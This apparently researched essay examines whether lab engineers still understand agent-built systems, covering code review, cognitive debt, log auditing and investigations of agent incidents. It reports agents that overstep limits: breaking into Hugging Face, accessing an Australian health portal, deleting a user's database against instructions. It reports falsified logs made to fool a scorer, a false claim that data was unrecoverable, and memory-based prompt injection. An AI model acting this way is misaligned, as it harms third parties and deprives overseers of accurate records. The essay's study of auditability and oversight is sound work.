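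When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted documentation, the results supported the first explanation, at least for files that agents wrote. Khatri looked at tasks on which an agent had failed only one to four tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not information. In one case, the agent built a whole compiler optimisation but introduced a bug, which does look like a lack of skill. In another, the agent should have renewed a login token ahead of time, but it waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice, but a maintainer of that library may well have known why it needed early renewal and could have explained it in the file in one sentence.

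Researchers could investigate such cases by showing each failed task to someone who knows the project and asking what she would have told the agent. They would add her answer to the file and run the task again. If the agent then succeeded, it had lacked know-how that people could have written down but hadn't. If it failed again, either the agent lacked the skill or she had been unable to put what she knew into words. They could then have her guide the agent step by step and note any advice she hadn't thought to give earlier.

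## Do the engineers still understand the systems they run?

Asking people what an agent should have been told about a project works only if someone knows the project. The Anthropic team that makes Claude Code can no longer assume that someone does. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and machines now do most of the code reading too. In October 2026 the team published an account of how it manages this, and other programmers seized on its claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code.

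### How the Claude Code team checks its code

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it joins the main code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, writes that this reading catches faults before they reach users and builds a shared understanding of the code across the team. Most of the account is about catching faults.

The number of changes has made that job very hard to do by hand. In Anthropic's main shared repository, the daily count rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At one minute each, reading 30,000 changes would take 500 hours every day. Claude Code has a separate repository, but its team faces the same pressure.

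Before an engineer opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change with a fresh context window. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each reported bug, and a separate pass checks for security problems. An unresolved finding blocks the change. A classifier estimates the change's risk and sets how many people must approve it. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the account, low-risk changes such as wording need no human approver, ordinary product changes need one, and changes to the riskiest code need two.

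Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have undone a fifth more changes than before. Part of the drop in the share could come from a larger proportion of small, safe changes, which take agents little work.

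The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. It tracks human approvals, human comments and the time a change spends waiting for a person, and it watches reverts and incidents to check that less human attention doesn't lead to more failures. These measures are sensible for that goal, but engineers could stop understanding their own code and none of the measures would change until something broke that the agents couldn't fix.

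### The case for not needing the whole picture

The headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) goes further than its summary, which reports a claim that nobody *keeps* a *complete* mental model. In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the commentator claudenews (2026) quotes the team as adding "we don't think anyone needs to". Almost everybody who has worked on a large program has lacked a complete mental model of it, but an engineer with no model at all couldn't predict what any change would do.

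That is a strong point in the team's favour. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, and each maintainer looks after a part. When maintainers need to know about another part, they read it or ask. As claudenews understands the team's position, Claude can now explain whichever part an engineer needs when she needs it. Claude reads the code as it is today, whereas a colleague may remember last spring's version or may have left.

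Human review also gave engineers less understanding than its defenders may remember. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, customers complained that many pull requests were skimmed instead of read carefully. At Anthropic, only 16% of pull requests received substantive comments before the company introduced automated review. A reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it, but that probably doesn't explain most of the other 84%.

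The comparison with Linux is limited because each part of the kernel normally has a maintainer who knows it. A team can manage without anyone who knows the whole system, as long as someone knows each part. But if an engineer asks for a result, accepts what Claude writes and merges it with no other person involved, there may be a part of the system that nobody knows.

The Claude Code team keeps people where it thinks their knowledge matters most. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), based on a talk by the team's engineering director, Fiona Fung, says she wants specialists to review security-sensitive code. When she joined, she noticed that the team lacked people with deep knowledge of computer systems, and she has made a point of hiring them. So in at least some areas, the team assumes that engineers need to understand the system well themselves.

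### Objections from other programmers

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the pseudonymous programmer paddo (2026) objects that every automated reviewer in the process is Claude. Copies of one model share blind spots, so five votes from them are not five independent opinions. In trials that replayed real changes from a working codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

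paddo also searched five weeks of logs and found 51 cases in which another company's model had reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of them it found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice. The numbers are rough. Claude itself decided which of the findings were real, some of the code had changed between the two reviews, and a single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases.

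A shared blind spot would affect explanations as well as reviews. If Claude misunderstood how refunds work when it wrote the code, it may repeat the mistake in a clear explanation to an engineer. claudenews asks how anyone would notice. An engineer who had formed her own understanding of the refund system might, and so might a model from another company. The fall in reverts doesn't rule out such misunderstandings, since an engineer can believe a wrong explanation for months before she acts on it.

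The team reports difficulties of its own. InfoQ mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and a control the team says it doesn't yet have. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. So a person takes over when the agents have failed to settle a problem, and must understand the change better than someone who approves an easy one.

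Some teams still have people read everything. On the programmer MacIver's team (2026), the person submitting a change reviews what Claude wrote, and then a colleague reviews it too. The team adopted this process after giving Claude more freedom led to a mess. In one case, Claude decided that a detailed specification for exchanging messages was too complicated and sent every message through a channel meant for control signals. MacIver eventually wrote that part by hand. Mistakes still get past both reviewers, partly, he thinks, because he habitually trusts that whoever wrote a change is competent.

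Anthropic also found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. In *The 80% Threshold*, Vaughan (2026) infers that the other two-thirds needed human judgement, and argues for human review on that basis. That doesn't follow, because those bugs had already got past whatever human review Anthropic had at the time. Catching them may have required better tests, or an understanding that neither the reviewers nor the agents had.

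### When questions stop going to colleagues

Anthropic had seen signs of this change a year earlier, in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). Its most capable models then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so what staff said about Claude's limits may no longer hold, though their comments about each other are probably less dated.

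Employees had begun taking their questions to Claude first. One sent 80–90% of questions to Claude, but also asked far more than before. If that person used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks thirty in all, with 85% going to Claude, colleagues still get four or five. That is a drop of roughly half, much less than 85%. Another employee depended on teammates 80% less and described the remaining 20% as crucial. About half of those interviewed said that collaboration on their team had not changed.

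Claude lacked some of what the engineers knew. One engineer called this the "cold start problem". The engineer knew a great deal about how the team's code worked and Claude began with none of that knowledge, so doing the task by hand was quicker than writing a prompt that explained everything. Instruction files and memories exist to solve that problem, and a lab in 2026 has much more of both. Claude Tag, the subject of an interview Willison published in July 2026, is an agent that Anthropic's staff instruct in their chat channels. It remembers what one team member tells it and applies that for the rest of the team.

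The employees also described losing understanding that better files would not restore. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the bug, so the engineer doesn't do that reading. One employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could then answer teammates' questions from memory, but now had to ask the AI. Others weren't worried, either because they could relearn the skills if necessary or because they had lost only minor ones. A few did some work without Claude to stay in practice.

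Anthropic calls the most serious of these worries the paradox of supervision. Engineers need coding skill to check Claude's work, and they may lose that skill by leaving the coding to Claude. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that looked very clever but was dangerous in a way that only someone with experience would have recognised.

Staff reported all of this about themselves, and they did not answer anonymously. Roughly half of them responded to a general invitation on Slack, which probably attracted people with strong views. The survey didn't test what anyone knew about Anthropic's systems, and we can't tell from it how common it is now to ask Claude instead of a colleague. But by June 2026 the Claude Code team had made this a rule. Under the heading "ask Claude, not the author", Anthropic explains that the team's engineers used to start by finding the person who had written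 the code. Now they start by working out what they need to know, then ask Claude.

### Knowing who knows

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner described how a group can remember more than any of its members. He called this transactive memory. Each person knows some things and knows who to ask about the rest. In a couple, one partner may remember when the car needs a service while the other keeps track of birthdays. They also pass new information to the right person, so a letter from the garage goes to the one who looks after the car.

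Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested this in 1991 with dating couples and pairs of strangers, who had to memorise items from different fields. The couples remembered more than the strangers when the pairs could divide the work as they liked, but less when the experimenters decided which partner should learn which field. The couples presumably already had their own way of dividing the work, and the imposed one interfered with it. The tasks lasted minutes and had little in common with running a cluster, but the result suggests that a new rule about who should remember what can disrupt an arrangement that people have never written down.

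In the invented stall, the engineer is her team's expert on jobs that stop overnight. Her colleagues know this, so they ask her about stalled jobs and tell her about stalls they have dealt with themselves. If they all start asking the agent instead, new staff never find out that she is the person to ask, and she stops hearing about other people's stalls. The next stall might have nothing to do with work on a rack, and she would go on believing that the two are linked even though an agent's run log already contained a counterexample.

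An agent could keep track of who knows what. The interview Willison published describes asking Claude Tag to watch for bug reports, propose a fix and notify the engineer who last changed that part of the code. Before agents wrote the code, that engineer usually knew something about it. But Claude Tag lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests, so the last person to change a piece of code may only have asked for the change. Anthropic concedes that asking who made a change is no longer enough when Claude has helped with all of them. It would be more useful for the agent to record who has diagnosed a fault in each part of the code or explained that part to someone else.

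The simulated interviewer that Zuin and colleagues built relied on employees to suggest whom to ask next. If people in a company got used to asking only the agent, those suggestions would become less reliable, and the agent would have no other way to find the engineer who knew about rack 14.

New engineers on Fung's team ship real code in their first week. Ghimire and Damian describe how teams coordinate through shared mental models, the overlapping understanding members have of the work and of each other. They cite research in which new developers build this understanding over weeks by reading code and talking to colleagues. Fung's new engineers are useful sooner, but they start changing the system before they have had those weeks. Whether they catch up later depends on how much they read and whom they talk to, which Fung doesn't report.

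### Cognitive debt

The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gap that opens when a system grows faster than its team's understanding of it. Her 2026 essay on the subject builds on Naur's argument about the theory in programmers' heads. Programmers have long used a similar term, "technical debt", for shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. A team with cognitive debt will struggle to change even clean code safely.

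Storey's main example is a team of students building a product for a course. After seven or eight weeks they could hardly make a simple change without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. She suggests that at least one person should fully understand every AI-generated change before it ships. In a later paper she adds "intent debt", the lack of a written record of a system's goals and reasons, which hurts agents as well as people. Recording the reason for a rule would reduce intent debt, but it would reduce cognitive debt only if somebody read the record.

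Student projects got into this state long before AI, so one team is weak evidence that agents caused it. *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026), from the software company mabl, describes a similar worry that a colleague raised after one of the company's first projects with a new agent framework. Writing code by hand forces a programmer to form a mental model of it. When an agent writes the code and the tests pass, she can skip this. That becomes a problem later, when the code breaks and she has no mental model to start from, or when she has to approve a change she can't evaluate.

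If that is right, people who understand the task better should cope better when an agent gets into trouble. Huxiu's *40万次Claude Code真实对话分析* (2026), a Chinese report on an Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, says that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. In sessions that ran into difficulty, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Experts gave up in 5–7% of these sessions and novices in 19%.

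The study, however, measured expertise within each session by how precise the person's instructions were, whether they asked for checks and whether they caught Claude's mistakes. Someone who catches mistakes is bound to recover from them more often, so part of the gap follows from how the study defined expertise. The figures also reflect how well people understood a task, and someone may understand a task without knowing the system well. Experts still failed to reach a verified success in 85% of the troubled sessions.

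Nobody has measured cognitive debt in an AI lab. A team could estimate it roughly by choosing a few merged changes each month, asking the engineer responsible for each to predict what would happen if a setting changed or a machine failed, then making the change or causing the failure to check. If the predictions got worse over time while reverts stayed low, the team would be accumulating debt that its current measures don't detect.

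### Does working with an agent teach people?

Agents might also leave engineers knowing more. A senior engineer in Anthropic's survey thought that junior colleagues who took their questions to Claude got better answers and learned faster, but missed being asked. Others said they now worked confidently on kinds of code they would once have been afraid to touch.

The best evidence that people keep what an AI assistant shows them comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 support workers at a business software company. During customer chats, an early assistant built on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family suggested replies that workers could send, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained the most, apparently because the assistant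 had learned from the chats of the company's best staff and passed on some of their methods.

The assistant occasionally failed and offered no suggestions. During these outages, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely. That is hard to explain unless they had learned something. In effect, they had picked up the best workers' know-how through the model.

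Engineers who work with agents have fewer chances to learn this way. The support workers read each suggestion before a customer did, and they dealt with similar problems many times a day. An engineer may see only the result of an agent's work, and the next crash is likely to have a different cause. The study also measured how quickly people worked, which is weak evidence of whether they could handle a problem new to both them and the assistant.

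In one of Anthropic's two infrastructure repairs, the data team carried out Claude's directions itself, so like the support workers it might well recognise the same problem next time. In the other, the engineer with the crashing training jobs could have learned just as much by reading the log, but the task didn't require it.

A trial with programmers found that it matters how people use an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, all of them took a quiz without AI. The programmers who'd had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. The assistant also didn't save a statistically significant amount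 of time.

In the AI group, programmers who asked for explanations, or questioned the assistant about code it had just written, typically scored 65% or more. Those who handed over the whole task or let the assistant do their debugging scored below 40%. The programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the better scores may partly reflect differences between the people. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, whereas a modern agent can do the entire job, which makes it easier to learn nothing. The trial also tested people learning an unfamiliar library over an hour or so. An engineer who already knows her cluster may need only a short explanation to keep her understanding up to date.

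### What incidents reveal

It is hard to tell from published incident reports whether engineers still understand their systems. An incident should test that understanding, because somebody has to work out what went wrong, but the reports usually cover the cause of the fault and include little about what the responders believed when they started.

One report does concern a product that Claude had largely written, Claude Code. In April 2026 Anthropic explained why users had found it forgetful. In March, the team had changed the program to discard Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it discard the reasoning at every later step as well. Human reviewers, automated reviewers, tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug, and the team took more than a week to find the cause. Two unrelated experiments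 made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company.

Anyone who knew about both experiments and the March change would have had a better idea of why staff weren't seeing what users saw. It isn't clear that staff would have known more about the product if people had written the code. Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated reviewer. With the relevant repositories to read, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. So a better model with more context may make up for some of what staff don't know, although by then Anthropic knew which change to give it.

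Responders also misunderstood an Anthropic system in an earlier case. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users over several weeks. In one of them, engineers rewrote some code and removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the software that prepares the model's calculations for the chips. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this code agents wrote. People make the same mistake with their own code, so a confused response to an incident is not by itself a sign of cognitive debt.

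A July 2025 case from outside the AI labs shows the danger of relying on an agent's account more clearly. Jason Lemkin, an investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database against his instructions. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked. He had no expert to ask and little understanding of the system himself. A more trusting user would have given up on recoverable data.

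A lab's engineers know far more than Lemkin did, and current agents are better. But the reports don't show how often responders accept an agent's explanation that they can't check. According to @IT, when a fault gets past the Claude Code team's defences, the team asks in its incident review which layer should have caught it. The team can use the answer to improve the tests or the automated reviewer. It could also ask the responders what they first thought was wrong, what changed their minds, and whether they can now explain the fault without opening Claude.

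## Can people reconstruct what the agents did and why?

A lab may be able to audit work that none of its engineers could explain from memory, because agents leave far more evidence of their work than people do. In the summer of 2026, outside investigators used such evidence to reconstruct much of a serious incident at OpenAI, but the record had gaps and agents had falsified parts of it.

### What a log adds to memory

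A run log records every command and its result more exactly than an engineer would remember them, as in the invented example of the stall. It can also include the reasoning text that the model generates as it works.

The most detailed public test of such records followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents that should have had no contact with one another began using a shared message board, and many of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, or run logs, with the agents' raw reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and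 Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The investigators worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could follow a discovery from the agent that made it to the agents that used it, and could read agents acknowledging that Hugging Face was outside their task. Investigators of a break-in by 700 people would not expect to find a written account of what each person had been thinking.

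A large record is useful only if it is complete and readable, connects actions with reasons, and lasts until somebody reads it.

### How complete the record was

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they tried to trace 15 of the board's messages about the attack to the agents that had written them, and succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, found with a simple search for any transcript that mentioned the board. The investigators learned only from this second set that agents had successfully falsified some of their records.

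In the final set, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six of the other seven to a likely author. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had lost recent activity when an agent's container, the closed environment it runs in, reset.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, and OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them all. The investigators estimated the times from points where a transcript happened to show one, for example because an agent had run a command that prints the date. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was around 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error of a few minutes hardly matters in an account of a four-day attack, but on a training cluster,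 where two agents might change the same setting a minute apart, it could lead an auditor to blame the wrong agent. A lab can avoid the problem by having its software add the time to every line of the transcript.

### Logs that agents can change

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain command results that an agent deliberately falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to deceive an automatic scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, although OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to recognise. They can't rule out subtler falsifications, because a successful one would look like an ordinary result, and their search missed some cases they already knew about.

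Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries. Some edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not change the transcripts that the investigators read, because a separate mechanism had recorded those. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* recommends that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack be independent. By the same reasoning, an agent that can administer a cluster should not be able to change the store that holds its logs.

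The message board had no such protection. By 19 July agents had administrator rights on the cluster that held it, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board much, because they found attempts to delete messages but none that succeeded. But they had no transcripts from those last days.

### Codex's encrypted instructions

An auditor may have every entry and still be unable to read some of them. Codex can divide a large task among subagents, each of which does one part. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a developer could once open the session files and see what the main agent had asked for, what each subagent had received and how they had split the work. Since early June 2026, Codex has encrypted the main agent's instructions to subagents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts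 instructions between AI agents*, the session history now has an unreadable string in place of the task description.

Vaughan notes in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* that the timestamps and stored files remain, but the content of the delegation is missing. Suppose a main agent wants a faulty machine, 14-07, taken out of service and delegates the job to a subagent, which removes 14-08. The developer can see that a machine is gone, but can't tell whether the main agent named the wrong one or the subagent misread a correct instruction. OpenAI can tell, because it holds the key needed to read the delegated instruction. A lab that uses another company's agents would therefore need that company's help to audit its own systems.

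OpenAI has not explained the change. Some developers suspect it wants to stop competitors from training models on the instructions. The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible reason, because OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate results so that it can pass them on without storing readable text on its servers.

On 13 June Ignat Remizov, the chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, asked OpenAI to keep the encrypted messages but save a readable copy for audit. Vaughan reports that his request was still open on 27 July, with no official answer. OpenAI has apparently made GPT-5.5's instructions readable again. In the latest reports, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, still encrypted their instructions, but the smallest, Luna, did not.

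Some of the reasoning summaries in Codex's logs disappeared too. One user checked 3,467 session files and found empty placeholders in 194 of them (5.6%), according to Hyrax (2026), a company that writes about the tool on its blog.

Even plain text can be hard to follow when agents have written it for each other. The first message on the July board consisted of the word "HELP", a task name, a bug number and "NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA". The agent wanted ideas about a bug whose output no other part of the program used. Other agents seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model doing similar work. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

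### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

An agent's logged reasoning can contain a sensible argument for an action but omit something in the input that influenced the choice. Liu and colleagues cite research that found that such reasoning often doesn't match how the model reached its decision. In one of the experiments they cite, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

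An agent on a cluster might write that it is testing rack 14 because technicians worked there yesterday, when a stale memory about the rack influenced its choice more. A lab could check by deleting the memory and rerunning the session several times. If the agent then usually started with a different rack, the memory had influenced it. To run this test, the lab would need to have kept the model and everything the agent had read. The outside investigators could not run such experiments on the main model in the July attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterward.

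There was some reason to trust the reasoning in these transcripts. Agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the results of commands but made no apparent attempt to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. Agents that expected people to check their reasoning might behave differently.

The investigators had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The labels also describe what the agents wrote, which is weaker evidence of their motives than an experiment would be.

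Authority was unclear as well. OpenAI had given the agents their original tasks, but on the board they took assignments from one another, and anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally posted as another and set off a response that neither had intended. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so others could check who wrote them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. If a lab lets agents give each other work, its logs need to connect each instruction to the agent that issued it and, ultimately, to a person who had the authority to request it.

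### How soon somebody reads the log

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. It opened public files and some private ones. Australian authorities said it had not reached any individual's personal data. OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency that summarised the company's disclosures.

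OpenAI found the incident 54 days after it happened. If the only record had been a Claude Code transcript under the default setting, the program would have deleted it more than three weeks before that discovery.

A repair can also destroy evidence. Agents at OpenAI were already exchanging messages in late June, before the board they used in the attack existed. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the agents' server to deal with a security problem, which erased those messages. The outside investigators saw just one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. If OpenAI had copied the old server first, the investigators could have checked this themselves.

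Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes other, earlier signs. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up the board they used to organise the attack. The investigators' scope did not include how OpenAI had interpreted the earlier evidence.

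The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI said in August it had extended its monitoring. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to use. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it within another three minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. The July agents had organised themselves in little more time than that, with 53 of them posting 1,188 messages in the first three hours of their board.

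So the slow part of the September response came after someone had started reading. Mediafax doesn't say what took the time, but a reviewer has to understand a run well enough to judge an alert, and someone needs the authority to stop the run. OpenAI has since revised its response procedures. It also found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some of them, the agent had sent requests to external services but hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, and OpenAI's process treated that failure as a sign that the agent had never got outside.

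Fifteen minutes is much better than 54 days, but the two incidents were of different kinds. OpenAI is still reviewing older activity for other incidents and has already notified dozens of organisations affected by its agents. It concludes that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents do. In practice, this means software will do most of the reading.

### When agents summarise the logs

Nobody could have read the July transcripts in six days, since many of them ran to millions of tokens. Nor could anyone read the everyday logs of a lab with tens of thousands of agents at work. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They asked the model to list entries that showed a given behaviour, explain each one and rate its importance. A person could then go back to the original lines.

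The investigators say they could not have done a comparable investigation in the same time without AI. They also believe a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for a while. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check.

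The model's summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the case, and its assessment was that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

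Another reason to doubt what GPT-5.6 Sol told the investigators is that about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another company could give a second reading, much as some programmers use one to review code Claude has written.

A lab could measure how often log summaries omit unusual events by staging some on a test cluster, such as an unauthorised change to a setting, and mixing their logs with ordinary ones. If only six of ten staged events appeared in the summaries, people would know how much to trust a summary that included nothing unusual. The staged events would have to vary, because a summariser that catches a changed setting may still miss a falsified result.

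### Who can change an agent's memory

When an agent acts on a memory, an auditor needs to know where the memory came from. The agent, its user, a colleague or another program may have written or changed it, depending on the product.

Outsiders may also be able to change an agent's instructions or memory. NVIDIA warns that agents treat AGENTS.md as trusted, even though other software may be able to write to it. Its security testers built a simulated project in which a malicious library exploited that trust. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes how an instruction hidden in a forwarded greeting can stay in the memory of a personal agent that reads its user's messages, and take effect a week later. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and has an interest in such warnings, but the delay would make an auditor's work harder,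 because the log of the harmful action would contain the memory but the message that planted it would be in a different session.

Version control solves part of this problem for memories kept in files. But if an agent works under an engineer's account, the history may show her name on a change she never saw. The history also doesn't show whether anyone checked the new text. Liu and colleagues warn that a false memory persists and spreads as agents build on it. Their proposed "knowledge objects" would record who had checked a memory.

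A useful history of the note that 14-07 loses data under load would identify the agent that wrote it, the session in which that agent ran the test and the engineer who confirmed the result, and would include any earlier wording. The note should also include the few lines of output from the failed test, because a link to the session is enough only as long as the session's log exists.

### What outside auditors would need

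From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent third party audit them every year for compliance with the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws but do not require an audit.

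The act covers risks from models that a lab uses internally, so it could apply to the agents that run training clusters. Developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026). OpenAI told Australia about the portal 30 days after identifying the incident, which may not have met the act's definition of critical.

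LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), mentions rules on access, reporting, retention and publication for audit results. Keeping audit results is different from keeping the agents' run logs, and without the logs an auditor can't test a lab's account of an agent's work. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can demand.

The July investigation gives an idea of what that should include. The investigators needed transcripts chosen by a rule they could inspect, a way to test how many were missing, and conversations with the staff who had assembled the data. They also needed more time than the two days OpenAI first offered, and OpenAI invited them back twice. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, especially if it has to trace the agents' behaviour to particular training runs. After six days, the investigators still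 could not say why a large share of the agents had stopped at about the same moment on 12 July.

The investigators also worked on terms that a regulator might not accept. OpenAI defined the period they could examine. The agreed scope left out how well its safeguards had worked, how far the intruders had got and whether its planned remedies would help. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledge that they made some judgement calls partly to keep AI companies willing to invite outsiders in. A legal duty to be audited would reduce that pressure.

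For routine work on a cluster, an auditor could start with a small sample of twenty changes that agents made in the past year, without telling the lab in advance which ones. She could ask the lab to produce, for each change, the command, the time, the instruction behind it, the person who authorised it and any memory the agent relied on. She would learn a good deal from how many changes the lab could document in full and whether it had to ask an agent to explain the rest.

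## Could a lab run or rebuild its systems if its agents were withdrawn?

A lab that has to ask an agent how its own systems work depends on that agent being available. During 2026, a government order made Anthropic switch off its two newest models with almost no warning. OpenAI told a large customer that it would stop supplying them, and later suspended much of the use of its best models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

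The effect on a lab would depend on what it had left. It might still have its agents and need them to rebuild something it had lost, or it might have only weaker agents, another company's agents, or its own staff. Agents have already rebuilt a large program publicly. The closest evidence on people working without agents comes from factories and weapons laboratories.

### Rebuilding with the same agents

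Claude Code runs on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot, or released the same memory twice, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

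The Zig code was 535,496 lines long, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked on the translation at once, and it took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is another of the company's own accounts of Claude's work.

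He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a file called PORTING.md. Agents then read the whole program to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and recorded their answers in a second file. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others, which had not seen the first agent's reasoning, looked for faults.

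None of the new code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. When they first ran all of Bun's tests, 972 test files had failures. Two days later only 23 did, and on 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The two guidance files explained how to translate Bun but didn't describe what Bun does. That information came from the old code, and the tests then showed whether the new code did the same. On one Linux system, the tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the agents could run them on the new version without translating them. No agent could have rebuilt Bun from the two files alone, but one with the old code and the tests could probably have produced guidance much like them.

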